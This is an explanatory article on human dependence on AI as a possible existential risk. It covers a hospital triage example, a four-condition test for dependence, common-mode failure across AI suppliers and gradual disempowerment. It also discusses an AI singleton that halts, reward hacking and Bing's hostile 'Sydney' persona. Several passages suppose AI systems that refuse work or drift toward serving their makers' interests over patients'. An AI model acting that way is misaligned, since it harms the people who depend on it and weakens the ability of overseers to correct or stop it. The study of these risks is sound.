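# Human dependence on digital minds as an existential risk

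## What it means to depend on a machine for survival

Human dependence on digital minds is a proposed source of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its civilisation or its influence over the future. The concern is that people, firms and governments may hand so much of their thinking to artificial intelligence (AI) that they can no longer manage without it. If the systems then stopped, or began to serve goals other than their users', the damage might be irreparable. Critics answer that people have long depended on machines and are often safer for it.

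Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what a system can do, which actions people permit it to take, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. In their view, the system would not need to be conscious or hostile, or to intend any harm.

### From reliance to existential dependence

A hospital might buy an AI system for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by how urgently they need care. In the first year, the nurses who used to do the sorting still work at the front desk. They read the system's ranking and sometimes overrule it, and when the software crashes they sort patients themselves, more slowly. The hospital relies on the system only in the sense that it uses it for a task, and could stop doing so tomorrow.

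After ten years, the hospital's triage system has worked well. The hospital has let its experienced triage nurses retire without replacing them, and it takes in more patients than any human team could sort. The younger nurses have never ranked a full waiting room by urgency. If the system crashes on a busy night, a patient with internal bleeding waits behind one with a sprained ankle, and people die before the hospital can bring in staff who know the work. The hospital has moved from reliance to dependence, because losing the system would do serious harm before anything could replace it.

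The words "in time" in that definition mean that dependence turns on whether a substitute can be put in place before the loss does serious harm. If the hospital loses its triage program, the harm begins within hours. If it loses its billing software, the harm may take weeks, long enough to buy another product. The hospital may therefore depend on the triage program and merely rely on the billing software, although it uses both every day. A fallback is whatever can take over before the harm arrives, whether people, older tools or another supplier. Withdrawal means any end to the service, and it makes little difference to the patients whether the cause is a fault, an attack, a refusal by the system or a decision by the company that sells it.

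A hospital in this position can still switch the system off. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsed procedures for switching over all make an interruption less disruptive.

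Nobody at the hospital chose to become dependent, and that may be typical. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, thought that overreliance, unlike a technical failure, grows unnoticed and reinforces itself, and so becomes very hard to reverse once institutions have absorbed it. The study's definition of overreliance combines two problems, trusting a system too much and being unable to do without it. A hospital can have the second problem without the first if it depends on a triage system that has never made a mistake.

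Dependence on AI systems is existential when it is so great that losing the systems, or losing control of them, could cause an existential catastrophe. One hospital's dependence on triage software does not endanger humanity. Existential dependence would have to span a great many functions at once, with AI systems balancing power grids, scheduling drug manufacture and routing food in most countries, and few people left who could do any of this work. People could also lose control of the systems without any of them crashing. Triage software, for example, might go on ranking patients but start ranking them by what earns its maker the most, and the hospital might be unable to function without it long enough to contest the change.

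Many local dependences could lead to one large failure in two ways. Several services may share a weakness, such as the same underlying AI model, and fail together, which engineers call common-mode failure. Or one failure may cause the next in a cascade, as when a power cut stops the water pumps. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the two and caution that simultaneous failures alone do not prove a cascade.

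### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The same authors distinguish three endpoints. Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation, even one unlike the present one, although people may still be alive. Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity has lost its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic means of regaining it, even if people are numerous and prosperous. People can avoid disempowerment without supervising every machine, so long as they can in practice challenge decisions and change the arrangements.

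Extinction is the hardest of these to reach through dependence alone. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human populations live far apart and differ in how much they need modern infrastructure, so a process that wrecked global institutions would need another mechanism to kill everyone.

Their more general warning is that severe disruption is not yet an existential outcome. A worldwide breakdown of services need not bring civilisation down, and a collapse of civilisation need not end the species. Nor does a long failure to recover prove that recovery is impossible: a claim of permanence needs its own account of why restoration would stay out of reach. They express this with an identity from probability theory. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a causal part, let E be the arrival of any of the three endpoints, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three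 once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The product covers disasters from which humanity fails to recover. The last term covers existential outcomes without such a disaster, such as a slow and permanent loss of influence. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, but to take an invented example, if the chance of catastrophe were 10% and humanity would escape every endpoint in 95 out of 100 such catastrophes, the product would be 0.5%. Arguing that a mass outage is likely therefore addresses P(C) but not Q. Even if societies could rebuild after an outage, the last term would be unaffected.

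### Four conditions

Whether a given dependence is existential can be put as a test with four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The function is essential.
2. No substitute is ready in time.
3. The provider may stop, or may serve other ends.
4. The loss cannot be undone.

The test is this reference's own. Its permanence condition comes from writing on existential risk, and its other conditions come largely from resource dependence theory, a branch of organisational research. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) traces the theory's account of power to Emerson, who held in 1962 that A's power over B comes from controlling resources that B values and cannot get elsewhere. Pfeffer and Salancik built on this in 1978. According to Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, they held that one organisation's dependence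 on another is determined by how important the resource is, how much discretion the supplier has over it and how scarce the alternatives are. Researchers have since used the theory to predict how firms behave in mergers and alliances, and Wry and colleagues report that the evidence largely supports those predictions. But the theory is about organisations, and the evidence on mergers cannot justify extending it to humanity and its machines.

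Pfeffer and Salancik split a resource's importance into the share of an organisation's inputs that it makes up and the organisation's ability to keep going without it. Triage software may take up a tiny part of a hospital's budget, yet the emergency department may be unable to run without it. Jaquette illustrates discretion with electricity, which every organisation needs but the electric company cannot simply refuse to sell. The condition used here is wider than discretion because it also covers a storm bringing down a power line that the company has a duty to maintain.

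Financial regulators use similar categories. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, lists criticality, concentration and substitutability as vulnerabilities where banks and other institutions rely on a few AI suppliers. To assess substitutability, it suggests comparing the cost and performance of widely used AI services. This is a weak measure of dependence because it can show that an equally good model exists, but not how long a bank would need to move its operations to that model.

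A case can meet some of the conditions and fail others. In the hospital's first year with the triage system, the function is essential and the supplier might go bankrupt, but nurses can take over within minutes, so the hospital does not depend on the system. After ten years the nurses are gone and an outage kills patients. Yet other hospitals can take in the sick and the staff can relearn triage within months, so society recovers from the emergency, however grave. Or suppose the owner of the only AI system that could read a lost ancient script deleted it. There would be no substitute, the owner would have been free to act and the loss might be permanent, but nobody would have needed the system to survive.

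The test applies less obviously to control. A system that never fails can still meet it if the system comes to serve other ends, people cannot replace it, and they never regain the ability to do so. People would then permanently lose their influence, though the service itself may run better than ever.

### What counts as a digital mind

The term "digital mind" has no settled meaning. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin (2024) use it only for a conscious individual whose psychological states arise from inorganic computing hardware instead of a brain. They call an individual conscious if there is something it is like to be that individual, as there is something it is like to feel a pain in one's foot.

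In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a projection for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) leaves open whether digital minds are conscious and identifies them by traits an observer can check: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the capacity to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system needs several of these traits, but not all. By this standard, Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. In the median projection, most are consumer products such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters.

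Neither definition identifies the machines that people might depend on to survive. A hospital may depend on a triage system that is not conscious and that barely qualifies under Shiller's list, because it gives intelligent answers but has no lasting goals or personality, whereas losing a game character would endanger no one. A broader sense is more useful for questions of dependence, so from here on "digital mind" means any AI system that does work that human thought used to do, conscious or not.

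### How far reliance has gone

In early December 2026, ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying ones, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI was also selling agents that stay on permanently and act without a prompt, although the user still confirms every payment. Estimates of AI use by firms vary a good deal with the sample and the question. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. In the round that ended on 4 October 2026, 24.6% of all businesses and 27.6% of those in health care and social assistance used AI (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share averaged 40.7% over six rounds, according to Willison's chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov,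 Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Governments have only partial data on this reliance. Fewer than half of the financial authorities that answered a Financial Stability Board survey collected data on AI in their sector every year, and none collected it more often.

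Most of this looks like reliance, not yet dependence. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its small-business programme in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, and 84% of the users had not changed the size of their workforce because of it (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Where the staff have stayed, many of the people who could take the work back are presumably still there, although they may get out of practice.

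Some survey answers suggest greater dependence. In a US Chamber of Commerce survey, summarised in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026), 78% of small businesses using AI expected limits on access to slow their growth, and 75% expected their profits to suffer. Slower growth would hurt these businesses, but it falls short of the serious harm that marks dependence. National averages pose a bigger problem because they can hide the few places where a failure would matter most. The Financial Stability Board acknowledges that surveys alone may not be enough to judge how critical an AI service is. Judging this, it says, takes a deep understanding of a firm's operations and of the suppliers, models and data that a whole sector shares.

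### Where the disagreement lies

The simplest fear is that the machines that run society will fail and society will fail with them. Writers on gradual disempowerment fear that humans will slowly lose influence as machines replace them in the economy, culture and the state, which could happen without the machines failing or anyone seizing power. Others worry that people will lose skills they no longer use, which is called deskilling. If enough skills are lost, the result is enfeeblement, meaning that humanity cannot run its own affairs without machines. Some also think the machines may have interests of their own, which would complicate any decision to switch them off or keep them working. Critics of all these views hold that depending on AI is ordinary and can make people safer.

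Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can at least inform. One is how earlier societies fared after they came to depend on new technologies. Another is whether being indispensable gives a provider power over its users; the electric company is an example of a provider without such power. It is also uncertain whether societies will keep a fallback when doing so costs money and the machines hardly ever fail. If the machines were lost and there was no fallback, people might rebuild within a generation, or they might never manage it.

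## The view that society would fail if the machines stopped

The fear that people could not survive the loss of their machines is older than the electronic computer. In *The Machine Stops*, the English novelist E. M. Forster (1909) imagined a future in which people live underground, each alone in a small room, while a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light, medicine and conversation. The Machine then gradually breaks down.

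The collapse takes years. First the authorities abolish respirators, which people need to visit the surface, and almost nobody minds because almost nobody wants to go. The Machine's designers, long dead, left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and no one alive understands the whole. When the music starts to wheeze and the bathwater to stink, people complain for a while and then get used to it. Then the Mending Apparatus, the part of the Machine that repairs the rest, needs repair itself. The light dims and the air goes foul, until one day the communication system breaks down all over the world. People pour into the tunnels, some yelling for respirators.

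The story meets three of the four conditions for existential dependence, because air is essential, people have given up the only substitute, and the Machine stops. It less clearly meets the fourth, that the loss cannot be undone. The underground cities are destroyed, but a dying character puts his hope in people he has met who live on the surface. A story is no evidence that anything like this could happen. Forster adds to the basic idea of a breakdown the possibility that the means of repair can fail along with everything else.

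In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) borrows the word "apraxia", the medical term for an inability to make coordinated movements, to describe what happens when one significant link in a technical system fails and the whole system stops or falls into chaos. He credits the economist Thorstein Veblen with an earlier version of the idea. Veblen thought that as industry became more specialised and standardised, it could tolerate less disturbance, until even the obstruction that businessmen routinely practise might bring it down.

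Not every link is significant. Winner observes that a household depends on its electricity company, but losing that household would hardly affect the company. Even an enormous system can therefore survive most failures, and the danger lies in the few parts on which nearly everything else depends. He also argues that natural structures maintain themselves, while artificial ones need constant attention and repair.

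The fear of apraxia has political effects too. In Winner's account, people who take the possibility seriously come to see keeping every major system running as a moral duty, and they regard interference by non-experts as malicious. This could deepen the dependence, because nobody would dare to switch a system off long enough to practise without it. Winner's examples are the 1965 blackout on the US East Coast and the energy crisis that followed the 1973 Middle East war. Both show how widely the effects of one failure can spread, but society survived them, so they are not evidence that such a failure could be fatal.

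### How industries come to need computers

Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that economies are losing the ability to go back to paper. Power generation, transport and food production once ran without computers. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that these industries come to depend on computers completely as they computerise, and that if the trend continues, switching the computers off will leave people without food, heating and medicine.

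The two authors state the trend without explaining how it comes about, but an invented example can show one way. Suppose a grocery distributor once kept two weeks of stock and took orders by telephone. Software now predicts what each shop will sell and schedules overnight deliveries, so the distributor has given up most of its warehouses and its order clerks. If the software stops, the shelves empty within days, and the distributor can't easily go back to telephone orders because it no longer has enough stock or clerks. The fact that people once managed without computers is therefore limited comfort. Most of the world still did in 1970, but it had fewer than four billion people to feed then and has more than eight billion now.

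A stoppage could also create new dangers. Turchin and Denkenberger point to nuclear plants, stores of spent nuclear fuel, weapons systems and dams, all of which become hazardous without intensive maintenance. They compare civilisation to a multicellular organism, in which a very small intervention can kill every cell. The comparison shows how a tiny cause can have a total effect, but people depend on civilisation less completely than cells depend on a body. Many people can grow food, and some already live with little help from industry.

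Turchin and Denkenberger make this argument while discussing computer viruses equipped with AI. They think a virus that hit only one kind of target would not cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. That would take many viruses at once, or one that could reach almost every computer. Even then, people might have time to prepare if the threat grew gradually, or might save the most vulnerable systems by turning them off.

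### An AI that halts

The same authors also describe a more extreme case, in which a single AI has gained control of the world. Writers on AI risk call such an AI a singleton. If it halts, the systems that depend on it stop too, which might include critical infrastructure, brain implants and the defences that hold off other AIs. Other machines, such as military drones, could go on operating without supervision and start a war. A more advanced singleton would be more dangerous if it halted.

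Turchin and Denkenberger name a long list of things that might make such an AI halt or malfunction:

- a hardware fault, such as a radioactive decay that flips one bit in the description of the AI's goals
- a new bug, which becomes more likely the more often the AI rewrites its own code
- a restart after a rewrite, during which the AI may lose control of its surroundings
- an old bug, left by the first programmers, that has no effect until very late
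- pieces of code that copy themselves inside the AI like a virus
- conflict between parts of the AI that pursue different goals, or with a copy that resists deletion
- a harmful message from an alien AI
- reward hacking, in which the AI finds a way to raise its own score and ceases to act on the outside world
- an infinite loop, or simply the completion of its task
- a philosophical dead end, such as the conclusion that its goals are arbitrary, that nothing it does can matter in an infinite universe or that it does not exist

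The list includes both everyday engineering problems and pure speculation. Bugs and failed restarts happen to every large computer system, but nobody knows whether an advanced AI could reason itself to a standstill. Turchin and Denkenberger also infer from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. This goes too far, because Turing proved only that no single method can settle the question for every possible program. Programmers can still prove that some programs will finish and that others will keep running.

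Turchin and Denkenberger themselves think that halting at this late stage is improbable, though they give no figure. They expect the danger from AI to peak earlier, after the first AI that can improve itself appears and before one AI, or a group of them, gains global power. They also hope that a superhuman AI would design a way to recover from most of its bugs, as an ordinary computer does when it restarts in "safe mode". A less centralised AI, built more like the internet, might withstand bugs better, but they think it would be more prone to wars between AIs.

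A scenario in which one AI rules the world is also hard to use to show the danger of a stoppage, because humanity may already have lost its influence over the future, whether or not the AI ever halts. The fear of a stoppage is more convincing without a single ruling AI. It requires only a large number of ordinary AI systems doing work that people can no longer do, and some reason why many of them might stop together.

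### From one stoppage to a general collapse

Suppose that an AI system balances supply and demand on a national power grid, and that it stops one winter evening. This withdrawal becomes a loss of function only if the control room no longer has staff who can balance the grid by hand. If such staff remain, a few dozen engineers have a stressful evening and most people never hear of it.

If nobody can take over, the power fails and other systems begin to fail with it. Water pumps stop, mobile phone masts run down their batteries, and food spoils in warehouses. Sienicki and Sienicki note that which functions depend on the failed component matters more than how many connections it has. They cite Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), who modelled networks that depend on each other and found that failures could cascade between them, making the coupled networks more vulnerable than each would have been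 alone. Applying these models to a real grid requires evidence about its actual connections and safeguards. A hospital with a generator and a month of fuel, for instance, would stop the cascade at that point.

The last step is a failure to restore the systems that have stopped. Repair crews need telephones to coordinate, and the telephones need the power that the crews are trying to bring back. Sienicki and Sienicki call this feedback, and add that a society may still have the equipment and expertise it needs but be unable to get them to the right place. Recovery plans can also rely on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace. In the example, the data centre that runs the balancing system draws its electricity from the grid that the system balances. Forster described the same problem in his Mending Apparatus, which itself needed repair.

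Collapse follows only if every step happens, which is why most failures stay small. Suppose, using invented figures, that one withdrawal in ten leads to the loss of the function, one such loss in ten spreads widely, and one widespread failure in ten cannot be repaired. Then one withdrawal in a thousand ends in collapse. Even a collapse would not yet be an existential catastrophe, because survivors might rebuild. But a calculation like this can understate the risk if one cause removes the main system, its backup and the tools for repairing both, because the later steps then become much more likely than after an ordinary fault.

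### Why several suppliers may fail together

The obvious protection is to use more than one supplier. How much this helps depends on whether the suppliers fail for separate reasons. If two hypothetical suppliers each have a 1% chance of failing in any year, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1% of 1%, or once in 10,000 years on average.

Now suppose that half of each supplier's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a flaw in software that both use. The shared cause strikes in 0.5% of years and takes both suppliers down. Each also keeps a separate risk of about 0.5%, but the chance of two separate failures in one year is tiny. If p is each supplier's yearly risk and s is the share of it that comes from the common cause, then

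P(both fail) ≈ s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

With p at 1% and s at one half, the chance that both suppliers fail in the same year is 0.5% + 0.0025%, or about 0.5%. They now fail together about once in 200 years, roughly fifty times as often as before.

| Number of suppliers | All fail in a given year, if independent | All fail in a given year, if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | about 0.5% |
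| 3 | 0.0001% | about 0.5% |

When the failures are independent, each extra supplier makes a total failure a hundred times less likely. With the shared cause, the second supplier only halves the risk and the third barely reduces it further. The actual difference is larger than these figures show, because two independent failures in the same year would probably fall on different days, so one supplier could cover for the other, whereas a shared cause can stop both at once.

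The size of the shared part is unknown, but engineers have long had reason to doubt that it is zero. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions decides the output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1986. In their experiment, 24 versions failed at least sometimes, and they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 different models, and also found substantial common-mode failure.

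AI models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. Even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may grow as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known. The errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the study also suggests causes particular to AI, such as training on much the same internet text. *Inferred Generative-Process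 Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

These studies measure wrong answers rather than outages, and two models that misread the same question could still run in separate data centres that never go down together. Shared errors could still lead to withdrawals. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single malicious prompt or unfamiliar situation could cause every agent built on the same or a similar model to fail, and people might then have to take all of them out of service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a small number of models already underpin applications in health care, finance and education, so a fault in one could affect several sectors at once. How often suppliers would go offline together depends at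 least as much on the chips, cloud services and power supplies they share, which experiments on models do not test.

### Restoring the machines from copies

The best reply to this view is that software is unusually easy to replace. When a dam bursts or an experienced surgeon dies, a replacement takes years. Unlike the Machine in Forster's story, which had no spare, a trained AI model is a set of files, and its owner can keep identical copies in several countries at little cost. If the hardware and power supply survive, engineers can load a copy and restore the service within hours, even without understanding what went wrong. If the newest version is faulty, they can go back to last month's.

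This answers much of the fear, because it would turn most crashes, failed restarts and new bugs into short interruptions. An interruption of a few hours can kill people in an emergency department, but it does not cause a national famine. Several items on Turchin and Denkenberger's list, including the flipped bit, would also be much less dangerous to an AI that somebody outside it could reload. A singleton might leave nobody able to do so, which is another difference between that scenario and a world of ordinary AI systems.

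Copies of a model are much less help when the hardware or the power is gone. A war or a very large natural disaster could destroy data centres, and the factories that make replacement chips may themselves rely on AI. A long blackout would have a similar effect, since a stored model cannot run without electricity. A copy of the model also doesn't restore the live information it worked with, such as where the lorries are and which patients have had their medicine, unless that was saved too.

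Some faults are present in every copy. A bug that appears after ten years of use might not stop the restored system for another ten years, which is ample time to find it. But if a particular date or an unusual state of the power grid triggers the bug, the restored system will stop again at once. A system restored after a cyberattack has the same weakness that let the attackers in, and they may have tampered with the stored copies as well. Engineers can usually repair such weaknesses, but that may take much longer than reloading a file.

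Restoring a system from a copy helps least when the original has not broken down. A government may ban the system, or its owner may withdraw it, and then nobody is allowed to run the copies. If that decision was a mistake, whoever made it can reverse it quickly. But if they stopped the system because it had become dangerous, every copy is likely to be dangerous in the same way. Similarly, if a system refuses to do its work or has begun to serve other ends, a copy will probably do the same. People would then have to choose between running a system they do not trust and going without what it provides.

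## The view that reliance hands over control without a seizure of power

People could also face that choice when every machine works as intended. Some writers expect society to keep running smoothly, perhaps better than before, while people hand over decisions one at a time, usually for a good reason, and gradually lose their say over how it runs.

### From Butler to Kaczynski

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, made an early version of the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Butler suggested that machines were evolving much as animals do, and that humans were breeding their own successors. He wrote that every day more people were spending their lives tending machines. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

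The letter is partly a joke, since Butler also looks forward to courtship between steam engines. He also moves too quickly from dependence to loss of control. A city can depend on its sewers without being governed by them, and dependence on machines becomes a loss of control only if decisions pass to them too. Butler also saw that the dependence ran both ways, since machines needed people to build, feed and repair them. He therefore expected machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, but only until machines could reproduce without human help.

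A treatise within Butler's 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon* adds competition to the argument. Anyone who neglects machines, or uses inferior ones, is "left behind in the race of competition", so people keep improving them even if this is against their common interest. The treatise's imaginary author accepts that people can no longer live entirely without machines, and proposes destroying as many as they can spare.

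In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that with a fast enough machine, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He rejected the common assumption that people can always step in because they built the machine. By 1960, a program that learned to play draughts could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. People might eventually understand why such a machine had acted as it did, but perhaps long after it had finished. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output, for example, unsold bottles may bankrupt the business before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

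Wiener's factory owner has a working switch and could use it without much harm, but lacks the information to know when. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician turned terrorist whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, described people who could not use the switch even if they knew they should. His passage reached a wide audience when Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. In his scenario, people let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better, until they have "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions". By then, the decisions that keep society going are too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". He expects neither that people will choose to surrender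 power nor that machines will take it.

Kaczynski also considers a future in which people keep control of the machines. In his view, a tiny elite would control the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. He compared the drift into dependence on machines to the overuse of antibiotics, which unintentionally produced resistant bacteria.

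### Why institutions serve people at all

Kaczynski does not explain why the machines' decisions, which people accept because they bring better results, should ever stop serving people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer an explanation. They argue that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want largely because they cannot function without people. Firms need workers and customers, armies need soldiers, and an idea needs somebody to repeat it. If machines could fill all these roles, institutions could thrive with much less reason to look after anyone. The argument consists of six claims:

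1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, are fairly well aligned with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
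4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse. A company can use its wealth to change the law, for example, and then use the new law to become wealthier.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

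This view depends heavily on the claim that systems serve people because they run on human labour and thought. The claim is hard to check because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has ever seen a society where people lacked the influence this gives them.

### How people might lose influence

People influence the economy by earning wages and spending them, which gives businesses a reason to supply what they want. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and that about 60% of GDP had gone to labour for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other jobs. If AI could do nearly all mental work better than people, there might be few jobs left to move to. Workers might not see this coming from their pay. In a simplified model in the paper, inspired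 by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In an invented example, people receive 80 of the 100 units of income in an economy. The economy then grows to 1,000 units, and people's income doubles to 160. Their share of income has fallen from 80% to 16%, so firms have less reason to make what they want. This is relative disempowerment. Now suppose that AI companies bid up the prices of land and energy until everything people buy costs three times as much. People's 160 units now buy only what 53 used to, so they are poorer than before the economy grew. If they can no longer afford what they need to live, the disempowerment is absolute. Joy had quoted a similar prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec that competing robot industries would drive the price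 of matter, energy and space beyond human reach. Moravec added that governments could tax those industries and support people in style, perhaps for a long while.

Culture is harder to measure, partly because it shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and customs as variants that compete to spread. A belief that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them, which limited its harm. If AI systems could keep a belief going among themselves, that limit would no longer apply. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Users could then get similar behaviour from other companies' models with a few lines of prompting. But people did most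 of the spreading, because Sydney fascinated them, so the example is only weak evidence that a culture could continue without people.

People could also lose influence over culture while producing more of it than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

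A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this need helped push rulers to share power. Even a dictator relies on guards and officials, who may refuse an order or join a coup. A state that lived off taxes on AI companies and automated its police and army would need anyone's consent less. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

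The closest real-world comparison is with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to depend less on their citizens. The evidence from these states is mixed, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so its example cannot show how a state would behave if it needed nobody.

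Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to keep another in check can shift the burden between them. If a government taxed AI companies to pay every citizen an income, for instance, the burden would move to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their living just as the government stopped depending on them for its revenue. Redistribution could still work, but only while voters kept enough political power to defend it.

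### Why each actor delegates

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may hand over important decisions even with so much at stake, because companies with strict human oversight would probably lose out to companies without it. This can happen even if every company would rather keep its people in charge.

Suppose two freight companies prefer to have their own managers plan routes and set prices, so that they understand what the business is doing. An AI system would do the work faster and more cheaply. The invented scores below combine each company's profit with the value it places on staying in control.

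| | B keeps its managers | B delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its managers** | A scores 10, B scores 10 | A scores 4, B scores 12 |
| **A delegates to AI** | A scores 12, B scores 4 | A scores 8, B scores 8 |

If B keeps its managers, A scores 12 by delegating and 10 by keeping its own. If B delegates, A scores 8 by delegating and 4 by keeping its managers. Whatever B does, A does better by delegating, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both delegate and score 8, although both would have scored 10 if they had kept their managers.

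The same result can follow even if companies do not reason this way, because those that hold out may lose customers until they close, leaving the market to those that delegated. Regulation can add to the pressure, because employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions for human workers but bear few such costs for AI. Firms may also stop training people for work they expect to automate, which makes it harder to return to human workers later. States face similar pressure when they compete over weapons and economic growth. In a 2024 study of competition between states, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, MacInnes and colleagues write that under such conditions "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

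A rule can change the outcome. If the government fined each freight company 5 points for delegating, a company that did so would score 7 instead of 12, or 3 instead of 8, and not delegating would be better whatever the other company did. Sienicki and Sienicki note that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the advantages of reliable systems can change the incentives. The dilemma would also disappear if AI made costly mistakes or customers insisted on dealing with people.

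Governments can fine companies within their borders, but no authority can reliably fine rival states. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries limit AI's influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. They also warn that firms gain more by evading a restriction when it sacrifices more value. They therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

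### The off switch

In principle, a company or government that regretted delegating to a system could switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki regard this as a practical safeguard in many settings. It works if people notice the danger in time, can reach the components responsible and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. Dependence undermines the last condition, since people without a workable alternative may be unable to bear the consequences of stopping. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, which takes knowledge, resources and organisation as well as the right to do so.

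For example, suppose the hospital's triage system starts to favour the patients who earn its maker the most, and five people a year die as a result. If the hospital switched it off, 40 people would die before new nurses had learned the work. A manager who looks only one year ahead would therefore leave the system on. Over ten years the system would kill 50 people, so switching it off would save lives. But next year's manager will face the same comparison, and the system may stay on indefinitely.

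More generally, if h is the harm the system does each year, T is the number of years the decision-maker looks ahead and C is the harm from stopping, then stopping looks worthwhile only if

h × T > C

As people become more dependent, C rises, and the system can do more harm before anyone finds it worth stopping. With C at 40 deaths and T at one year, the manager would tolerate up to 40 deaths a year.

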